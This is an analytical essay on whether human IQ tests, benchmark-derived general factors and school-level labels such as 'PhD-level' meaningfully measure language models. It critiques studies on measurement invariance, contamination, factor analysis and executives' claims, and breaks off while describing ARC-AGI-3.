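In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) claims that intelligence tests have no validity for machines, partly because the training data include many similar tests and memorising them would be enough for a high score. This claim is too broad, because whether it is true may depend on the model and the test, and researchers can check each case.

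Sühr and colleagues call it an ontological error to treat a language model's score on a human test as a measurement of the human trait without establishing the measurement model again for the new kind of test-taker. They compare giving a language model such a test to strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but if it showed zero, nobody would conclude that the robot was dead. In *Position*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, they conclude that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests specific to AI.

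Their worked example is a personality questionnaire item that asks people how far they agree that they are someone who "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". In a sample of 470 people, the item had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait accounted for about 36% (0.60²) of the variation in answers. The team then gave the questionnaire to GPT-4 a hundred times, with the temperature at 1 so that its answers could vary. The item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.25, so the trait accounted for about 6% of the variation, and the item was almost as strongly related to neuroticism.

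That is one item from one questionnaire and one old model, and the team had to leave out 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4's answer to each never varied. But other checks of questionnaires agree with the result. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises earlier work in which three models took the same questionnaire. The models tended to agree with both an item and its opposite, and their answers did not group into the five traits that the test is built on. Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of internal consistency, could still look acceptable despite these problems.

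*GYROval* (2026) describes a larger study by Meyer and colleagues, which covers 56 models and 29 questionnaires. Many questionnaires ask about a trait in both directions, with items such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". People who agree with one kind of item tend to disagree with the other (correlations from −0.69 to −0.82), but models that agree with one kind tend to agree with the other too (+0.61 to +0.81). Response bias, such as a habit of agreeing, accounted for 9% to 16% of the variation in people's answers and 81% to 90% of the variation in models' answers. On these questionnaires, then, models differ mostly in how they use the answer scale.

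This result does not automatically extend to IQ tests. Matrix puzzles have right answers, unlike questionnaire items, and a model cannot solve a puzzle by agreeing with it. The questionnaires show that invariance can fail badly, but data from reasoning tests are needed to establish whether it also fails for those tests.

In a post written under a one-hour limit, Cremieux compared Claude 3 Opus with people on a test of 26 matrix items. Claude took the test fifty times with the items typed out in words, while the human data came from an existing sample of people who had taken it with images. A model with one latent trait fitted the human data very well, and the loadings of groups of items ranged from 0.77 to 0.90. The model could not be fitted to Claude's data, because a factor model explains why some test-takers do better than others and Claude gave almost the same answers in every run.

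Cremieux then compared which items were hard for people and for Claude. If τ and λ were the same for Claude as for people, the items that people often got wrong should also have been harder for Claude. Groups of people with different amounts of training found the same items hard, but Claude's results were unrelated to theirs. The typed format could have caused this difference, so 36 people recruited on Discord took the typed version. Their results resembled those of the other people and correlated at −0.08 with Claude's.

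This is the most direct evidence here about a reasoning test, but it is weak, coming from an informal study of one model from 2024. With 26 items, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of −0.08 runs from about −0.45 to 0.32, so the model's results could still be related to how hard the items are for humans. If newer models get nearly all the items right, the comparison will be uninformative for them too, because no item will be hard for them.

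Fifty runs of Claude are more like one person sitting the test fifty times than like fifty people. Sühr and colleagues consider it an open question whether a model counts as an individual or as a whole population whose members appear when the prompt or the random seed changes. Someone who compares different models instead needs a representative sample of models, and it is not obvious what that would be. At the time of their paper, one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them versions of a few originals.

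### Questions the model may have seen

Contamination, the presence of test questions or close variants in a model's training data, is the usual cause of scores like the 134 in the leaked-item example. It raises τ for the leaked items, which makes the model look able regardless of its actual ability.

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, looked for contamination in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects. They searched the web for 513 of its questions and counted a question as contaminated if the results contained the correct answer word for word and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. By this rule, 13.8% were contaminated. A question on the web may not have been in a given model's training data, so this measures how many questions are available online with their answers, not how many a model has memorized.

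They also had GPT-4o reword 100 questions and tested six models on both versions. If a model knows the subject, the wording should matter little. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4% when the wording changed, and to 54.5% when the question also described things indirectly instead of naming them. Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 each lost almost 15 points on the indirect version. But GPT-4o rose from 58.8% to 67.7% on the reworded questions. It had written them, so they may have suited it, and any mistakes it made in rewording would have lowered the other models' scores for reasons unrelated to memory. DeepSeek-R1 got only 29% of the original questions right, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so a fault in how the experiment read its answers is a more likely explanation than memory.

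The researchers' most striking figure is that 72.5% of the questions showed signs of memorisation. To get it, they hid either a wrong answer option or the longest word in the question and asked the model to fill the gap. A model that reproduces a wrong option word for word has very probably seen the question, and this happened 14% of the time. But the 72.5% also includes every question where a model guessed the hidden word, and a reader who has never seen a question about photosynthesis can often supply a missing "chlorophyll". The researchers compare these guesses with picking a word at random from the vocabulary, which is far too weak a baseline. The experiments support a moderate effect from contamination that differs between models, but do not show that models had memorised most of the exam.

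The site Tracking AI gives models both a public IQ test and one it keeps unpublished, which allows a simpler check for contamination. In April 2025, o3 scored 136 on the public Mensa Norway test and 116 on the unpublished one, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. The 20-point gap could come from contamination, or from harder questions or less careful norms on the unpublished test, and the two scores alone are not enough to tell which. Giving both tests to a group of people who had seen neither would help, because they should get about the same IQ on each if the norms are right.

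### How the published rankings arrive at an IQ

Tracking AI's method is the closest to a human IQ test, since the models answer puzzles written for people. Its scores are averages over the last seven runs, according to TAO Daily. CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* reports that Tracking AI gave GPT-5.4 Pro an IQ of 150 in 2026, higher than 99.96% of people. VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* (2026) puts the same model at 145. The samples of people used to set IQ norms include almost nobody with scores this high.

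AI IQ, a site by the entrepreneur Ryan Shea, estimates models' IQs from 12 AI benchmarks rather than from an IQ test. The benchmarks are in four groups, which cover abstract, mathematical, programming and academic reasoning. Shea converts each benchmark score into an IQ with what the site calls "hand-calibrated difficulty curves", averages the results within each group and then averages the four groups. He limits how much the easier benchmarks, and those more open to contamination, can raise a score. Missing results lower a model's score. In mid-May 2026, GPT-5.5 led with about 136, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with about 132.

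The hand-drawn curves take the place of the norm sample in a human test. VentureBeat notes that Shea displays the curves but has not published the raw data or the exact formulas, so others cannot reproduce the conversion. His curves may be sensible, but different ones would have given every model a different IQ. The site itself calls the IQ scale a metaphor, according to *AI benchmarking site maps LLMs on a human IQ scale*.

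*What AI scores while we can still keep score*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, derives an IQ from rarity instead. About five Americans a year win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, out of about 4.1 million born in the same year. That is one in 820,000, which corresponds to an IQ of 171 on a bell curve, so the essay assigns a "Math-IQ" of 171 to a model that performs at gold-medal level. But most of the 4.1 million never train for the Olympiad, and each country can send only six contestants. The rarity of gold medals therefore reflects interest, coaching and the limit on team size, as well as ability.

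Different methods give widely different IQs for the same generation of models. AI IQ puts GPT-4-turbo, from 2023, near 75, which is in the bottom 5% of people. The largest models that Abdelkarim and colleagues tested, all from the GPT-4 era, scored between 111 and 131. Differences between versions of GPT-4 can hardly explain such a large gap, so most of it must come from the choice of test and the way results are converted to IQ. A headline that gives only "IQ 136" omits this information.

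### Eight perfect scores and 10⁻¹²⁰

Some critics of these scores make the opposite mistake and claim to have proved that no comparison with people is possible. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Mohan Reddy, 2025) tested models on four abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, including crystallised knowledge (what a person has learned, as opposed to fluid reasoning on new problems). Each answer received two marks, one for exactly matching the expected answer and one from a language model that judged whether the answer contained the right idea.

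On crystallised knowledge all eight models in the results got 100% for exact matches, while the judge gave them between 25% and 62%. Reddy calls the perfect scores impossible and calculates the probability that eight models would all get 50 items right:

P = (1/2⁵⁰)⁸ ≈ 10⁻¹²⁰.

The formula gives each model a 50% chance on each item and treats the 400 answers as independent, so it gives the probability of eight perfect scores if every model guesses. Nobody thinks models guess when asked for the capital of France. If each model had a 99.9% chance of knowing each answer, the probability of eight perfect scores would be 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 67%. If they all knew the answers, it would be 1. Eight perfect scores don't show that a test is invalid, since eight adults would also be expected to get full marks on a spelling test for six-year-olds.

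The disagreement between the two marks needs an explanation, but Reddy's example shows the opposite pattern from the results. In the example, a model answers that the capital of France is Paris and adds some history. It fails the exact match, because the expected answer is the single word "Paris", and the judge gives it full marks. In the results for crystallised knowledge, the exact-match marks are perfect and the judge's marks are low. The abstract describes exact-match accuracy on these tasks as close to zero and, a sentence later, as 100%. An error in the marking program would explain all this much more easily than a deep incompatibility between human tests and machines. The IQs also look odd, because four of the eight models have exactly 85, 100 or 115 under two different scoring methods. These values are the average and one standard deviation either side of it.

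Reddy is right that exact matching can lose a model marks for a long answer, but this is an ordinary scoring problem that anyone who gives models a test with short expected answers has to deal with. On fluid reasoning, where neither way of marking gave scores stuck at 100%, the two correlated at 0.69, so they agreed fairly well. His conclusion that comparing human and machine intelligence is "meaningless" needs much better evidence.

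### What the scores are still good for

A test can track models' progress even if it doesn't measure intelligence. If a later model correctly answers more of the same unseen questions, it has become better at those questions, whether or not they measure an underlying trait. o3 scored 116 on Tracking AI's unpublished test in April 2025, and ETtoday reported a score of 136 for GPT-5.6 in 2026. Leaked questions are unlikely to explain that rise if the test has stayed private, but it may not have, since testing a commercial model means sending it the questions. Abdelkarim and colleagues similarly defend IQ tests as a standard measure for tracking models over time.

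The human IQ scale isn't needed for that purpose. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracks models with an index that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it is open about the scale being arbitrary. IQ scores are attractive because people already know what 130 means for a person, but that familiarity misleads them when the score is given to a model.

Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are valuable for ranking models. They cite work by Recht and others, who rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks and found that the models' ranking held even though their accuracy changed a good deal. A ranking can therefore be trustworthy even when the scores are not. They add that the order is stable only among models trained on the same data, which is seldom true of competing companies' models and never true of a model and a person.

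Some human tests may turn out to work for models once someone has checked them. *MindShift* (2025) describes an attempt to check the MMPI, a long clinical questionnaire about personality and mental health. When the prompt told a model to have a certain bias, large instruction-tuned models moved their scores in the expected direction at least 95% of the time. The MMPI also contains pairs of similar items that detect careless answering, and these flagged the models whose results were unreliable. *MindShift* concludes that the test is valid for language models, but I think the evidence supports a weaker claim. A model that can play a depressed person on request understands what the questions are about, which is different from having a stable trait of its own. Part of the other evidence is Cronbach's alpha, which can be high even when the structure of the test has broken down.

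Researchers also disagree about how strict the requirement of invariance should be. *GYROval* discusses an index of how much people value freedom and equal opportunity, which researchers use to compare countries. Sokolov found that only one part of the index worked the same way across countries. Christian Welzel, who created the index, rejects the strict requirement. Dismissing every score that lacks full invariance would also mean dismissing many accepted comparisons between people. But language models fail much more seriously when their answers to opposite questions rise together, whereas people's answers move in opposite directions.

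Researchers can also test what a score predicts. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) sets out three checks for a human test: whether a model's score stays stable when the items are reworded, whether it relates to other test scores as expected in theory, and whether it matches what the model does in practical tasks. Sühr and colleagues report that the tests in that study, on sexism, racism and morality, failed the practical check. The same checks would suit an IQ test. If models with higher IQ scores also wrote better code and made fewer mistakes in long documents, the score would be useful for choosing between models, even if it measured something other than human intelligence.

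## The general factor in model test scores

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even in different subjects. This is the strongest evidence that models have something like an IQ. The evidence only compares models with one another, so it doesn't require test items to work the same way for models and people.

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in people. Those who scored well on one mental test tended to score well on the rest, and he proposed a single quantity, general intelligence or g, to explain this. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between human ability tests at 0.45 to 0.50. They report that a general factor, a single dimension along which people differ, typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in scores.

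### How correlations become a share of variance

To get such a percentage, researchers first rescale every test so that its scores have a variance of 1. Five tests then have a total variance of 5. Principal component analysis looks for the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from one test-taker to the next (the squares of the weights must add up to 1). The variance of that sum, λ₁, divided by the number of tests K, is the share that the first component explains. If every pair of tests has the same correlation r, the best weights are equal and

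λ₁ = 1 + (K − 1)r, so the share is [1 + (K − 1)r] / K.

If five tests all correlate with one another at 0.5, the largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix is λ₁ = 3, which is 60% of the total variance. If the tests were uncorrelated, the share would still be 20%, because each test contributes a fifth of the total. At the same correlation of 0.5, two tests give 75% and twenty give about 53%, so a percentage from a short list of benchmarks tends to look more impressive than one from a long list.

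Factor analysis applies the equation for IQ test items, with its loadings and error term, to whole tests, and it allows more than one latent trait, or factor. Kearns (2025) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that principal component analysis leaves out the error term, so it counts some of each test's noise as part of the component. In factor analysis, a general factor's share is the sum of its squared loadings divided by the number of tests.

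### What the model data look like

In March 2024, Ilić and Gignac collected data on 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Many were near copies of others, which could have inflated the correlations. After removing near-duplicates, partly by comparing names, they had 591 models with scores on 12 tests. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73. The general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance in the scores (the sum of its squared loadings, 7.87, divided by the 12 tests).

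Both figures are higher than the human ones. Ilić and Gignac think this is partly because the models' tests were longer and more reliable, since a model can answer ten thousand questions without getting tired. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests were also rather similar. None involved spatial reasoning, and nine of the twelve scores came from parts of the same exam, MMLU. Human verbal tests, which are also similar to each other, correlate at about 0.55 to 0.60.

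Ilić and Gignac had expected the tests to fall into four groups that psychologists use for human abilities, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge. That analysis failed because it produced negative variances, which are impossible. The correlations give some idea of why. A score for algebra, statistics and econometrics correlated at 0.86 with health knowledge, but only at 0.63 and 0.73 with the two other scores meant to measure quantitative knowledge. So the models had a general factor like the human one, but without the expected subdivisions. They leave open whether the factor is intelligence or achievement, meaning what the models have learned from their training.

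A later analysis with different benchmarks also found a general factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed results for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

They also gave ten models three tests from neuropsychology, and the models' combined scores on these correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks. Scores on one part, matrix puzzles shown as pictures, correlated at only 0.09 with the benchmark average, although psychologists regard such puzzles as a good measure of reasoning in people. With ten models, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.57 to 0.68, so this is only a hint that the general factor leaves out some visual reasoning.

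The highest percentage of variance explained by the first component comes from the smallest sample. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but 58% of the table was empty. Only 19 models had results on all five benchmarks in the main analysis, which cover general knowledge, elementary arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component explained 90% of the variance.

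The paper's text reports that all 28 correlations among six benchmarks are positive, but six benchmarks have only 15 pairs (6 × 5 / 2), the number in the accompanying figure. The 28 correlations are among a set of eight benchmarks (8 × 7 / 2), as the abstract states. The error is small, but the correlations in the two sets differ. The lowest among the eight is 0.42, while in the set of six, the programming benchmark HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, correlate at only 0.04.

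### One score in practical use

If benchmarks mostly rise and fall together, it makes sense to combine them into one number. Epoch AI's index for tracking models, the Epoch Capabilities Index, does this. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and expects the model's score on the benchmark to be

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A program then finds the values that best reproduce the known results. For example, on an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score about 73%, and a model with a capability of 130 about 27%.

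The index makes it possible to compare two models that weren't tested on the same benchmarks, as long as other models link those benchmarks together. This is useful because benchmarks become less informative as models improve, and newer ones replace them. In Krakauer's table, early models have no scores on the newer benchmarks, and developers often no longer report the older benchmarks for recent models. The drawback is that the formula predicts the same ranking of models on every benchmark. If one model is better at programming and another at reading diagrams, the index can only average over those differences.

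A few components can also predict results on new tasks. Kearns describes work by Ruan and colleagues, who had seven benchmark scores for each of 77 models. The first component explained about 80% of the variance in the scores, and the first three explained about 97%. Ruan's team used these components and the results of weaker models to predict how stronger models would do on other, more complex tasks. Their predictions were more accurate than predictions based on model size or training computation.

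### What scale alone could produce

None of this requires a general ability inside any model. Suppose each of five benchmark scores is the sum of a shared effect of scale and some independent noise. Scale here means model size, the amount of training data and the computation spent on training. In symbols,

x_i = s + e_i,

where s has a variance of 1 and each e_i has a variance of 0.25. Each score then has a variance of 1.25, of which 1 is shared, so every pair of scores correlates at 1 / 1.25 = 0.8. The first component has λ₁ = 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2, and it takes 4.2 / 5 = 84% of the variance. But among models of the same scale, s is a constant. Only the noise varies, and every correlation is zero.

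A general factor across models describes how models differ from one another. A single model has one score on each benchmark, so its scores alone contain no correlations from which to extract a factor. The factor also need not correspond to anything inside each model. For example, richer towns tend to have better libraries, swimming pools and roads, so ratings of these across towns would show a strong general factor, but no town has a general facility that makes its roads and its library good.

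In Ilić and Gignac's data, a model's score on the general factor correlated at 0.54 with its number of parameters (weights and similar adjustable numbers), so parameter count accounts for about 29% of the variance in those scores. The relationship was steepest below about 10 billion parameters and weaker above that.

Kearns used a larger sample, 4,395 models with scores on 19 reasoning tasks, which include tracking shuffled objects and recognising sarcasm. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. When Kearns subtracted the part of each score predicted by the model's parameter count, the average fell to 0.48. If scale were the whole explanation and parameter count measured it perfectly, the correlation would have fallen to about zero. But parameter count is a crude measure of scale, because two models of the same size may have learned from very different amounts of text. The remaining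 correlation could come from a general ability or from the parts of scale that Kearns had no data on.

Krakauer controlled for release date instead, since newer models tend to be better at everything. Psychologists similarly compare each child with others of the same age, because children's scores on all tests rise as they get older. With the time trend removed, the average correlation among the five benchmarks was 0.71, and the first component explained 77% of the variance. So improvement over time doesn't fully explain the factor. It could still reflect scale, because companies release large and small models at the same time.

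A cleaner test would be to train many models with the same size, amount of data and computation, but with different mixtures of text or training methods. If the models that were better at mathematics were also better at history, scale could not be the reason.

### Has the factor weakened?

The "rise and fall" in Krakauer's title refers to the share of variance explained by the first component. On four benchmarks, this share was 79% among models released up to February 2023, 92% in the year or so after that, 80% in mid-2024 and 64% from September 2024. Krakauer attributes the change to companies all making bigger models by the same recipe at first, then beginning to specialise in areas such as long reasoning or code.

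Those percentages come from 3, 8, 7 and 4 models. With so few models, some scores will correlate by chance. If four models each had four unrelated scores, the first component would still explain about 60% of the variance on average, and with three models it would explain about 72%. The figures of 64% and 79% are therefore barely distinguishable from chance. Krakauer accepts that four models are too few for a statistical test, and he found no significant second factor in any group he could test.

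The fall from 92% to 80% is less likely to be chance, but it could have happened without any change in how the models work. On the five-benchmark version, the average score rose from 59% to 80% between the same two periods, and scores near the top of a test have less room to differ. In the earlier example, halving the variance due to scale while leaving the noise unchanged lowers each correlation from 0.8 to 0.67 and the first component's share from 84% to 73%.

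Krakauer also looks for specialisation by removing the general factor (the first component) from the scores. After the removal, 7 of the 10 correlations among the five benchmarks are negative, and the average is −0.24. He takes this as a sign that models trade one skill for another, but removing the component produces much of this pattern by itself. The benchmarks have nearly equal weights, so removing it is roughly the same as subtracting each model's own average, and a model that is above its average on one benchmark has to be below it on others. Five scores made up of only scale and noise would have an average correlation of −0.25, almost exactly what Krakauer found. However, competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlate at 0.59 after the removal, and elementary arithmetic and programming at 0.53. Noise would seldom produce correlations that high with 19 models, so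 there may well be real groups of skills.

### Separating scale from ability

Kearns tries to account for scale within the statistical model. The aim is construct validity, meaning that a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Two mathematics benchmarks should correlate more with each other than with a history benchmark. If all benchmarks correlate equally strongly, there is no evidence for a separate mathematical ability.

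Unlike ordinary factor analysis, the proposed "structured capabilities model" lets each latent ability depend on the logarithm of a language model's parameter count. It also lets scores follow an S-shaped curve, since scores on a hard task may stay at guessing level until models are quite capable, and scores on an easy one may level off near 100%. Ordinary factor analysis of the 19 tasks gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance explained by the factors. The new model gave three sizeable factors, at 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a proxy for size, and that including size shows it to be "illusory".

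Kearns's own comparison undermines this conclusion. A version with the S-shaped curve but without parameter count gave 41%, 37% and 14%, nearly the same split. So the curve broke up the dominant factor, and adding parameter count made hardly any difference. The three factors could also correlate, and scores on all three rose with model size, so there may still be a general factor above them. Psychologists describe human abilities with this kind of hierarchy, placing g above several broad abilities.

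Kearns also tested how well each method predicted the top fifth of scores on a task it had not used to estimate abilities. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model and 1.47 for principal components. The difference was far from significant (p = 0.64), so it does not show that the structured model predicts better. Parameter count alone did much worse, with an error of 3.56. Abilities estimated from other tasks therefore help predict scores in ways that parameter count does not, which is evidence against treating the general factor as just another name for model size.

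### The same doubt about people

A defender of the comparison with IQ can reply that g is also a statistic about differences between people. Krakauer separates psychometric g, the pattern in the scores, from psychological g, a single capacity that causes it. The pattern is well established, but its cause is disputed. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that tests could correlate because each draws on a sample of many small processes and the samples overlap. According to another theory, mutualism, abilities help one another to develop, as when better reading makes it easier to learn history. Neither theory requires a single underlying capacity. If IQ can be meaningful without one, the lack of such a capacity in models doesn't by itself rule out an IQ-like score for them.

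Reddy claims to settle the matter with a "theorem" that a general factor in models depends on correlations in the training data, the constraints of the architecture, sensitivity to prompts and the way text is split into tokens, none of which has anything in common with human g. These influences are plausible, but listing them doesn't prove the claim, especially when researchers still disagree about what causes human g.

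Psychologists still use g mainly because it predicts outcomes outside the test, such as educational attainment and job performance. Different test batteries also yield nearly the same g, with correlations above 0.95. There is less evidence of this kind for the general factor in models. It helps predict scores on other benchmarks, which is how Ruan's team used it, but that is weaker evidence than if it predicted how well a model will do someone's job.

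Another difference is that developers know the benchmarks, train with them in mind and may release only the models that score well, whereas nobody designs people to do well on a set of tests. The correlations between models' test scores therefore depend partly on what companies decide to build. If half of the companies trained their models mainly for programming and the other half mainly for mathematics, the correlation between programming and mathematics scores could become negative, even if the underlying technology stayed the same.

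## School levels and the single scale of intelligence

A school level, like an IQ, places a language model on the same scale as humans, but people assign it without giving the model a test. The best-known levels come from remarks by people who built or promoted the models. They have compared GPT-3 to everyone from a toddler to a high school student.

### Three people grade the same models

On 8 June 2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, spoke at Dartmouth's engineering school. The Tom's Guide article *ChatGPT could be smarter than your professor in the next 2 years* quotes her as saying that GPT-3 had "maybe toddler level intelligence" and that GPT-4 had the intelligence of a smart high schooler. She expected "PhD level intelligence for specific tasks" in the next couple of years. When asked for a date, she said "A year and a half, let's say", according to The Decoder's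 *OpenAI CTO says AI could reach PhD level in certain fields*.

In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary schooler and GPT-4 to a smart high schooler. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, placed GPT-3 and GPT-4 higher when the company launched GPT-5 in August 2025. He said that GPT-3 felt like talking to a high school student, GPT-4 like talking to a college student, and GPT-5 like talking to "a PhD-level expert" in any topic (BBC, *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*).

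| Model | Murati, June 2024 | Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Altman, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | none given | preschooler | none given |
| GPT-3 (2020) | toddler | elementary schooler | high school student |
| GPT-4 (2023) | smart high schooler | smart high schooler | college student |
| GPT-5 (2025) | not yet released | not yet released | PhD-level expert |

Murati compared GPT-3 to a toddler, while Altman compared it to a high school student, who is about fourteen years older. They also disagree about how much GPT-4 added, since Murati compared GPT-4 to a teenager and Altman compared it to a college student. Aschenbrenner uses his own levels to forecast another jump by 2027 as large as the one from preschooler to high schooler, but someone who started from Altman's levels would have predicted much slower progress.

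Part of the gap may come from Aschenbrenner and Altman using the name "GPT-3" for different models. Aschenbrenner specifies that he means the "clunky old GPT-3" of 2020, not GPT-3.5, the much better model people may know from ChatGPT. Altman may have meant GPT-3.5.

But they had no procedure to follow, and they seem to have looked at different things. Aschenbrenner asks what would have been impressive in a child of a given age. He bases GPT-2's level on a hand-picked story about unicorns, although the model could barely count to five. Altman's remark about GPT-3, which eNCA quotes at more length, is about reliability: "maybe you get a right answer, maybe you'll get something crazy". A level based on a model's best work may differ from one based on how often it makes mistakes. Murati and Aschenbrenner agree on GPT-4, but both had worked at the same company and may have picked up the phrase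 there.

Aschenbrenner also puts the levels on a graph, beside an axis for "effective compute", which is training computation adjusted for more efficient algorithms. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *AGI by 2027?* that the relation between the two axes is arbitrary. He is right, since the essay doesn't establish how much computation separates an elementary schooler from a high schooler. A critique in Lawfare calls the smart high schooler a "leap of faith" and notes that it is the baseline for the argument. Aschenbrenner himself calls the analogy "highly imperfect", and his forecast also relies on trends in computation and benchmark scores.

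### Turning "PhD-level" into a test

Elliott (2024), in *OpenAI’s Mira Murati has it all wrong*, a column in Dartmouth's student newspaper, complains that nobody on stage asked Murati what "PhD-level intelligence" means. Elliott supposes that it means a higher score on a set of 448 multiple-choice questions that are hard to answer with Google. That description matches GPQA, a science benchmark. Aschenbrenner reports that people with a PhD in a question's subject get about 80% right, while those with a PhD in another science barely beat guessing, even after more than half an hour with Google. So a model that scored 80% in biology, chemistry and physics would be unlike almost anyone with a PhD.

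Degrees are a poor guide to test scores even among people. The paper that introduced MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems, reports that a computer science PhD student who did not especially like mathematics scored about 40%, a result Aschenbrenner cites. The best models reached 50% by mid-2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4, but outscoring that student on high-school mathematics was not a reason to call them PhD-level.

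In *What is "PhD-Level Intelligence"?* (Computational Complexity, 2025), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow proposed defining the phrase as the ability to understand a well-presented research paper or talk in the field. Many PhD programmes test this with an oral exam on papers the candidates have read. Fortnow questioned GPT-5 about two recent papers on Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network. One paper shows that the algorithm is optimal and the other that it is not. He would have liked less technical answers, but thought the model would probably have passed such an exam.

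His readers raised some good objections. One wrote that an oral exam works for people because they can't remember a lot of material without understanding it. A model might be able to, so the exam has the same kind of hidden assumption as an IQ test. Another pointed out that the newer paper cites the older one, which should make the apparent contradiction easier to handle. Readers also offered a rival definition, under which a PhD-level system is one that a supervisor can direct to write a thesis.

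Fortnow agreed that earning a PhD takes original research, and as of September 2025 he had not managed to get models to make real progress on open questions. His experience is now out of date, since OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving long-standing open problems, including the cycle double cover conjecture in mathematics.

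Fortnow's definition is still an improvement on the three remarks, because a model could fail it. Murati's qualification "for specific tasks" also helps make her claim testable, since researchers can check one task at a time. *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future* (Golec, 2024), the engineering school's report of her talk, includes that qualification in its opening lines, but the Tom's Guide headline omits it.

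### What a level implies about a person

School levels are cumulative. Someone doing a PhD has normally finished high school and can do most of what a high school student can. Calling a model "PhD-level" therefore suggests much more than expertise in one subject. It also suggests broad knowledge, sound reasoning, consistent answers, an ability to learn from mistakes and some practical sense. These develop roughly together in people because they all take years of growing up, and because schools tend to hold back students who fail the earlier stages. Developers train language models differently, so there is no reason to expect the models to have the same combination of abilities.

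In The Yale Review, Mitchell uses the term "jagged intelligence" for excellent results on some problems combined with surprising failures on similar ones. Marcus had described GPT-4 similarly in June 2024, as better than a smart high schooler at some things, worse at others and reliable at very few. He wrote that even if it had a robot body, he would not hire it for jobs high school students often do, such as lifeguarding or working in a restaurant or grocery store. He added that smart high schoolers often do original work and that GPT-4 did none. Language models have since produced original mathematics, so that last criticism no longer applies to language models in general.

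His doubts about ordinary jobs have held up better. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, released a benchmark in which nine language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot. Laurente-Ticong describes the results in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. Each model wrote code to direct the robot, separate software kept it balanced, and the models had five practice runs at each task. All nine got full marks for walking through a warehouse without moving the packages. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first overall, also played a toy piano perfectly. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes in the rack. In a separate experiment, seven of the nine broke a dish at least once after the researchers had told them it was fragile.

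Some of this failure may have little to do with the models. The main difficulty was grasping, which is affected by the software between the model and the hand. In another experiment, Astra controlled physical robot arms that had to stand three bottles upright. The same model succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original control software and in 10 of 10 with a better version. The benchmark measures what a language model can do with a particular robot, which is what matters to an employer, but it is less informative about the model's own practical sense.

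Evidence about consistency is also mixed. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that, by OpenAI's figures, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions about real reports and spreadsheets correctly on all five attempts. Without the score for single attempts, one can't tell how many of the remaining questions the model sometimes got right and how many it never did.

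Lists of simple things that models can't do go out of date quickly. The forum post *Let’s stop making “Intelligence scale” graphs with humans and AI* describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, could write computer code but produced 401 words when the author asked for exactly 269. A commenter then tried OpenAI's o3, which got the number right. The author also cited Gemini's trouble with a Pokémon game, but had to add a correction because Gemini had finished it. Mitchell's example is a word problem about picking kiwis, with the irrelevant detail that five were small. In 2025 researchers at Apple found that such details made every model they tested do substantially worse, but that result doesn't show how models in late 2026 would do.

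### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system learns from experience, which comparisons to a school level take for granted. It is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, compares models with people. About 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, played the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. A system that needs fewer actions has learned the level from less experience.

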